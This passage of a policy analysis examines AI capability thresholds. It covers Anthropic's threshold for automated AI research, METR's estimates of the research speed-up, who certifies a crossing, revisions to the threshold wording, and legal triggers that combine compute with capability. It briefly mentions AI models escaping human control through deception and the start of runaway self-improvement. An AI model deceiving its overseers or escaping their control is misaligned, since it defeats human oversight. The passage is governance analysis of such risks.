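The doubling itself is easy to misread. AI progress multiplies from year to year, so a doubled rate means two years' multiplication in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which together make a ninefold improvement. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81. Progress at double the rate therefore means an improvement of about 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold. If G is the improvement in a year, then on these figures

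speed-up = log G / log 9

An 18-fold gain in a year would be a speed-up of only about 1.3. To reach an 81-fold gain while compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three times their old rate of improvement.

Anthropic also warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gap between them. Cotra works at METR but wrote independently and had no part in its study of Anthropic. Cotra estimates that for overall progress to double, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. If that improvement depends about equally on labor and on compute for experiments, the boost to labor has to be the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work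 faster, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff estimates of this kind have been doubted before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that AI is as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes.

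### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's early evidence on automated research, presented in its February 2026 risk report, came from internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but did not think the evidence established it. METR (2026) found that the survey revealed little about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

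In its system cards, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as on the expected trendline and Fable 5.1's contribution to internal research as in line with current trends. Comparing a model with a trend can miss the doubling that the threshold is about, because the model can be on the trend even if the trend has become steeper.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, and that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

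The private version, which METR read, was less definite. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures for one leading indicator. In Anthropic's own example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. The public statement was literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

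METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. These positions are compatible, since someone who put the chance of a crossing at 35% could hold both. In July, a legal duty would have applied if it took effect whenever Anthropic could not rule out a crossing, but not if it required proof of one.

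### The estimates for October

METR also studied Anthropic's pace for 11 weeks between August and October. Most of its team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score.

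The result depends on several choices in the analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The estimate changes even more under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
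|---|---|
| From one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Judgment of most of the team for October 2026 | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval for the main analysis is wide enough that the choice of condition decides the outcome. If it is a 95% interval, and the uncertainty above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is 2 or more is about 40%, which is not nearly enough to prove it or rule it out. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so one that included all the sources of uncertainty would be wider.

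The estimates also changed over the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card, and then to about 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. These unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. With public models alone, a skeptic could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

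Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

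### A crossing declared in advance

Anthropic announced its formal decision in the documents for its planned public sale of shares, three versions of which Zinner compares. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the determination did not depend on what it had observed from current models.

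A day earlier, Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Both documents can be right, because the card concerned one model, while the filing concerned the pace of the whole company, which depends on a series of models and on how people use them. If a statute attached this duty to "a model", a certifier would be unsure which model had crossed the threshold.

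Acting on an expected doubling has a practical advantage, because much of the evidence arrives late. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the faster research has produced a model and someone has tested it. By then, researchers may have been using that model for months to build its successor. If Anthropic had to observe the doubling first, its new precautions would start well after the acceleration they were meant to address.

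The disadvantage is that outsiders have little to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. An outside reader can compare 1.97 with the line at 2, but has no such figure for November 10. The clause also leaves open what happens if the next few models improve more slowly than Anthropic expected.

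### Baseline, cause and forecast

Everyone in this dispute accepted that the threshold was 2, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. One reason is that METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the policy refers to the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. If three generations of models within that period improved 25% faster than the average, a pace of twice the average would be only 1.6 times the fastest stretch. METR itself noted that Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow spell before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, that year's pace is too high for a baseline without AI, and the true speed-up is larger.

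Cause is even harder to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. The same problem arises with individual models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzes the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, considers whether the model was just larger than its predecessors. If so, the gain might be temporary and owe more to compute than to automation.

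An 80% contribution from AI more than satisfies the third part of Anthropic's definition, which only requires AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. The second part is harder to satisfy if, as Zinner understands it, the "rate we'd expect" means the rate without significant help from AI. If the overall speed-up is 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate. Progress with AI is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times what Anthropic would have expected without it. On this reading, the overall speed-up would have to reach about 2.7 before AI had doubled the expected pace. A certifier who compared the new pace only with the historical record would find the threshold met at 2.

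The forecast also requires a judgment that measurements of present models cannot settle. Two people who agree on today's speed-up may disagree about next year's models because one thinks the gains will continue and the other expects research to run short of compute or good ideas. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) found "significant disagreement" about what measurements of AI research ability imply for the pace of progress.

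Still, the number narrowed the dispute and made Anthropic's claim easier to criticize, even though it did not make the answer certain. The estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody had to consider whether AI had sped up progress tenfold. METR could take Anthropic's private figures, calculate 1.97 and object that "less than a factor of 2" understated the speedup. An evaluator who thinks a company has understated "significant help" can't make a similar calculation.

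Legislators could make the test more like a blood-alcohol limit by fixing the conversion, as California did for breath samples. If they named one index, one baseline period and one method of dividing up the causes, two certifiers with the same data would nearly always agree. But the index would cover mainly tasks with clear answers, and METR could not tell how far the gains extend to open-ended research. A developer might also tune its models to the benchmarks in the index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure" as they improve.

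Anthropic's policy also mentions the possibility of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that bring milder duties. If one had been set at a speed-up of 1.5, the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card would have reached it in late September, about six weeks before Anthropic declared the main threshold met. Some of the same disputes over baseline and cause would have arisen, but with less at stake and more time to resolve them.

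## Who decides that a threshold was crossed, and who may change it

When the evidence leaves a lot of doubt, as it did about Anthropic's pace of research, the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide. METR could publish its estimates, but only Anthropic could declare the threshold met. Anthropic could also rewrite the threshold, and had done so as recently as July. A legislature that writes a capability trigger therefore has to choose who decides whether it has been met and who may revise it.

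### Five possible certifiers

The certifier could be the developer, an evaluator the developer chooses, a licensed auditor, a public body or a court.

| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Deepest on its own models | None | Days or weeks | Bad publicity, sometimes a fine |
| Chosen evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | High, but few people | Partial | Weeks or months | Lost reputation |
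| Licensed auditor | Fixed by law or contract | Still to be built up | Depends on who pays | Probably months | Lost license, lawsuits |
| Public body | Compulsory, if a statute allows | Varies | From the industry, less so from politicians | Probably months | Court review, political blame |
| Court | Whatever the parties must disclose | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Strong | Often years | Reversal on appeal |

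The developer can usually determine fastest whether a threshold was crossed because it already has the data and the staff. OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities to a finding. But a developer also bears the burden of whatever its finding triggers.

METR is the best known of the evaluators that developers choose, and Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Licensed AI auditors are still mostly a proposal, and the usual model for them is financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and it can bar a firm from the work. Among public bodies, the European Union's AI Office has the clearest legal powers.

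A court would normally be the last to decide whether a threshold was crossed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. A judge might therefore have to decide whether a company had applied its own threshold correctly. Expert witnesses would explain the tests, as one did for the breath machine in *McNeal*, and many of these witnesses would probably come from the few organizations that already evaluate models. By the time the court ruled, the company could have released the model in question and several newer ones, but the ruling would guide later decisions.

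### How Anthropic decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer base their decisions on a Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers of the company's models. Specialists draft one every three to six months, and colleagues criticize the draft before the two officials make the final decision. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which are a large part of applying a clause like "significantly help".

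The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

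Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if two conditions hold:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
2. The public version is "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make this finding.

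Under the first condition, outside review is required only after Anthropic declares that a threshold has been crossed, so the review is a poor check on a mistaken refusal to declare a crossing. The condition also leaves out weapons, so a finding by Anthropic that a model had crossed its threshold for novel biological weapons would not by itself require outside review. The Trust can fill these gaps because it has been able to request a review of any Risk Report since April 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

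Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. METR reviewed the research sections of the February and August reports, although the company had not yet declared any model highly capable.

The November declaration makes the first condition harder to apply. The duty of outside review depends on a *model* having crossed the threshold, but the declaration concerned the company's overall pace rather than any one existing model. On a strict reading, the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, might not cover any highly capable model. That reading is hard to reconcile with the policy's table, which lists outside review among the company's plans for this threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps decide whether the report is adequate, would have to resolve the conflict.

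Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best long-term solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.

### What METR could see and publish

METR gained increasing access to Anthropic through its 2026 reviews. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Around the same time, it ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

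METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report shows why outside information matters. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that anyone had used the model to automate a major field of research. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The review appeared in May, after Anthropic had described a stronger model, Mythos Preview.

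The review did not cover some of the evidence. Anthropic's argument relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen part of this material through other projects, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

In the autumn METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and Anthropic's internal use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

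In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

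In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices. Press reports described similar terms quite differently. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasized that the company could not veto the evaluators' conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasized that it could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Both can be true, because an evaluator may be free to publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it.

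The redactions are a serious limitation for a capability trigger, because a second certifier has to be able to check the first one's work if the two are to reach the same answer. An outside expert can recalculate METR's estimate from public benchmark scores, but cannot check the judgment that METR based on the redacted material. Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the report at all, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

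Critics also question whether METR is independent enough, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that the free tokens are worth a great deal of money and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

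METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy that requires it to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. Under Anthropic's conditions for the reviewers its policy requires, the reviewing organization may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved may have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. These conditions do not cover friendship or shared offices. Gyges thinks METR would fail the legal test for an accountant.

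METR's conduct is some evidence in its favor, since it publicly criticized a Risk Report twice in 2026, first for weak evidence and then for understating the acceleration (the 1.97 figure). The harder problem is that METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no power to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic made its own declaration five days after METR's November report, but it had already warned investors on November 2 that it might soon make one. An outsider therefore can't tell how much METR's review contributed to the decision.

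### Public bodies in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority the access that METR has to negotiate. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied with the law. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can demand access to a model through its programming interface or source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

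A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class, it can send a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. This lets people outside both the company and the government start the process. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules only in August 2026, so little is known about how quickly an alert leads to a finding.

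The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their own assessment. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, even when outside evaluators test the model.

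Britain's AI Security Institute has strong technical staff but started without legal power to demand access or block a release. It tested the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works similarly. In 2024 its predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release.

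Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights are public. The American center tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. A government may therefore find it easier to check a foreign model that anyone can download than a more capable one that an American company keeps on its own computers.

METR works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so these bodies are less separate than they look. A public certifier that is legally independent of the industry can still depend on the same small group of experts, at least until governments train or hire more of their own.

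### Auditors and levels of assurance

American companies have promised to bring in outside auditors too. In September 2026 several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. One of these, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

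The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards. A promise to hire an auditor is also weaker than a promise to accept the auditor's findings. Hiring one could still change a threshold decision, because a chief executive who overrules an auditor has to explain why, at least if the audit becomes public.

A deeper audit can establish more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. As the levels rise, auditors take less of what the company gives them on trust, and they move from mainly assessing a particular system to examining the whole organization.

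| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice at the time | Recommended for all developers of leading models |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

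METR's autumn study, which used interviews and internal data, seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But if a law required a certifier to be sure that a developer had hidden nothing important, the certifier would have to reach AAL-4, which nobody could do when the proposal appeared.

An assurance level also differs from the certainty that a trigger requires. An AAL-4 audit might establish, with no risk of deception, that there is a 40% chance the threshold was crossed. A legislature would have to set both how thoroughly the auditor must verify the company's account and how probable a crossing must be to activate the trigger.

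Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient firm. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the accounting board, could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Audit findings would lapse when their main assumptions stopped being true, so a finding that a model was below a threshold might lapse when its developer added new tools. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organizations that could supply such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have useful experience but also an interest in the result.

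Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Financial auditors check accounts against accepted rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies rarely make standardized claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can develop standards by arguing about it. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that publication has limits, because some details are legitimately secret and others take an expert to interpret.

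The two positions suit different triggers. For a threshold like the 80% pass mark on Protocol 4, an auditor could verify that the developer followed the protocol and reported the right score. For "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise", the auditor would mostly replace one expert judgment with another. That may be worthwhile if the auditor has less to gain from the answer than the developer, but it doesn't make the answer more predictable. EconoTimes reports that when METR's team moved into Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

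### Rewriting the threshold

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also propose changes to the policy, including the wording of the thresholds, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Trust.

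Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) made the largest change to the thresholds for AI research, replacing two thresholds with one. Of the old thresholds, AI R&D-4 covered a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely, and AI R&D-5 covered one that could dramatically accelerate progress. The new threshold covers a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, Anthropic had already interpreted AI R&D-5 this way.

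The lower threshold therefore disappeared. Suppose a model could do everything a junior researcher does but raised the overall pace of progress by only 30%. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, the model would cross no threshold for AI research. Some of the same analysis might still appear in a Risk Report, as Williams and Freund note, but Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case.

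Revisions in April and July then changed the remaining threshold, which in Version 3.0 had depended on what a model could do. Except for the case in which models replace Anthropic's whole research staff, the threshold now depends on how fast AI is actually improving, or how fast the company expects it to improve. That pace is now compared with the fastest extended period before AI helped much, instead of with 2018 to 2024.

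In July, Anthropic also settled whether AI would have to speed up overall progress or only offset a slowdown. Suppose the usual pace is 1, and a shortage of new ideas would have cut it to 0.6, but AI tools raise it to 1.2. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, yet the pace is only 1.2 times its old value. Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the trend might simply continue. The new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the August Risk Report's assessment of the company's models.

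The threshold for novel weapons changed in May, with version 3.3. The new text is narrower in some respects and broader in others.

| Part | Version 3.0 | Since version 3.3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Narrower |
| Task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design and deploy one from start to finish | Narrower |
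| People helped | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Well-resourced teams | Somewhat broader |
| Baseline | None | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Broader, if certifiers would have used newer models |
| Harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Broader |

Anthropic wrote in the policy's list of changes that the update "revises" the threshold to track the danger better. The company called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company terms, quotes the card in its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and notes that Anthropic made this judgment on its own.

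Anthropic argued that its earlier reasons for finding a model below the old threshold would also show it to be below the new one. If so, models that had passed as safe would still pass. But to be a clarification, the change would also have to keep models that were above the old threshold above the new one, and the argument doesn't show that it does. The argument would hold equally well if the new threshold were simply harder to reach.

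Mythos 5 is the natural test of the change because Anthropic assessed it in June, a few weeks later. Anthropic's view was that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This comes close to saying that the model crossed the threshold as worded in February, "significantly help threat actors". Under that wording, Anthropic could still have denied a crossing by arguing that the weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19, or by keeping to the less literal reading it had adopted in April. Under the new wording, it needed neither argument. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that one.

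A company can also keep the threshold and change what crossing it requires. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. The explanation is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

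Such revisions can have legal effects. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require anyone's approval. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what California can enforce, but it writes the rules that bind it in both documents.

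### The incentive not to declare

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy in February partly because of what declaring a crossing would have required. Under the earlier versions, reaching a higher threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. As Williams and Freund recount the argument, this gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, and could have misled the public about the risk.

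The earlier formula for choosing a standard of proof, F / (F + M), shows how strong this incentive can be. A developer bears most of F, the cost of an unnecessary duty, in delays and lost sales. It bears only some fraction k of M, the cost of a missed crossing, because most of the victims of an attack would be other people. If it considered only its own costs, it would wait until the probability of a crossing, q, was high enough that

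q > F / (F + kM)

If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, society does best to treat the threshold as crossed once the probability passes 10%. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss, but all of the harm from a false alarm, would wait until the probability passed 53%. This incentive affects even honest people, because the evidence is ambiguous enough that someone who puts the probability at 30% can describe the crossing as unproven.

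A regulator may err in the other direction. If officials take the full blame for a disaster but feel only a tenth of the harm from a needless restriction, then by the same arithmetic they would act when the probability of disaster is only about 1%. Moving the decision to a public body therefore changes the bias but doesn't remove it.

One answer is to attach lighter consequences to declaring a threshold met, and Anthropic has largely done this. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the implied promise to pause and turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, the definite consequences were mostly plans for better security, monitoring and reporting. A stronger commitment applies if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model. It must then delay development as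 needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition is met.

The November declaration is consistent with the idea that companies are more candid about crossing a threshold when the consequences are milder. Anthropic made it before the doubling had been fully measured, and volunteered it to investors, who might not have welcomed it. However, a securities filing creates its own pressure to disclose, because a company that hides a material risk from investors can be sued. The declaration is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if crossing a threshold meant stopping work.

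In August, Mowshowitz wrote that the documents in which AI companies set their thresholds should be taken seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find some way to ignore the event. If a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, Mowshowitz expects the company to act as if it had crossed. Anthropic's handling of its novel-weapons threshold fits the first half of this prediction fairly well. In April the company set aside a literal reading that many models already met, and in May it replaced the wording. Anthropic also protected Opus 4 without finding that the model had crossed a threshold, which resembles the second half, although the company's policy at the time required that caution.

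If the prediction holds, companies are using their thresholds as rules of thumb, in Schauer's sense. Mowshowitz would prefer them to honor a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a commitment made in advance is meant to bind people who will later be under pressure to release a model. He thinks a company should sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones, but only for much stronger reasons than companies now require, especially when a decision is pending.

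The case for allowing revision is that early thresholds were often badly worded. In 2023 Anthropic required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify those safeguards. It has also said that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Holding a company to a badly defined threshold wastes money and attention, and may lead its staff to treat the whole policy as a formality.

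Williams and Freund accept a form of this argument, although they first reacted negatively to version 3.0. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause that let it relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk. The third option, which Anthropic chose, was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more information. They prefer this option because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

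Their argument supports changing a promise that a company cannot keep. It gives less support to changing a definition shortly before applying it to a new model, because the company may already know which wording the model would meet. A legislature could let companies change such promises but apply new definitions only to models whose training began after the change. Mythos 5 was presumably in training before May 26, so Anthropic would have had to judge it by the February text. It might then have had to declare that the model had crossed the threshold, even though it blamed loose drafting for that result. The practical effect would have been modest, because both versions called for the same response, which was to extend existing protections to more kinds of use.

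## Laws that combine a number with a capability test

The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States do not rely on capability triggers alone. Their drafters also use a compute threshold, and the way they join the two determines which models a law covers. Let C be the compute used to train a model, N the number in the law, and K the finding that the model has the capability the law describes. One possible law covers a model when

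C > N or K

This catches a small model that turns out to be dangerous, but a developer below N can't be sure of being exempt. Another possible law covers a model only when

C > N and K

A law that covers a model only if it exceeds a numeric threshold and has a specified capability gives developers below the threshold certainty, but it misses every dangerous model they make. Some laws have the same effect in stages. They use the number to decide who has to test for the capability, so nobody has to test a model below the threshold.

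### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" twice, first in words and then in numbers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research organization LawAI, quotes both definitions. The worded definition required a model to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping with weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

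The drafters settled some questions that company policies leave open. A model counted if someone could "easily" modify it to perform at that level, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt it. But the drafters gave no values for "easily", "high levels of performance" or "substantially lowering the barrier".

The order required the Department of Commerce to write a technical definition and update it regularly. Until it did, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. The reporting duty also covered companies that only intended to develop such a model, whose capabilities could not yet be tested.

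For general-purpose models, the placeholder threshold was therefore the only test that determined whether a company had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final definition, so the capability test was never used for this purpose.

### From "or" to "and" in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on advanced AI, began with a version of the first formula. The text the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with fewer operations, if they used enough compute that people could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison used common benchmarks of general performance, so the added clause concerned overall ability rather than any particular danger.

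That clause would have lowered the effective number as algorithms improved. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the estimate given earlier, then t months after the middle of 2024 the equivalent amount of compute is

10^26 × 2^(−t/9)

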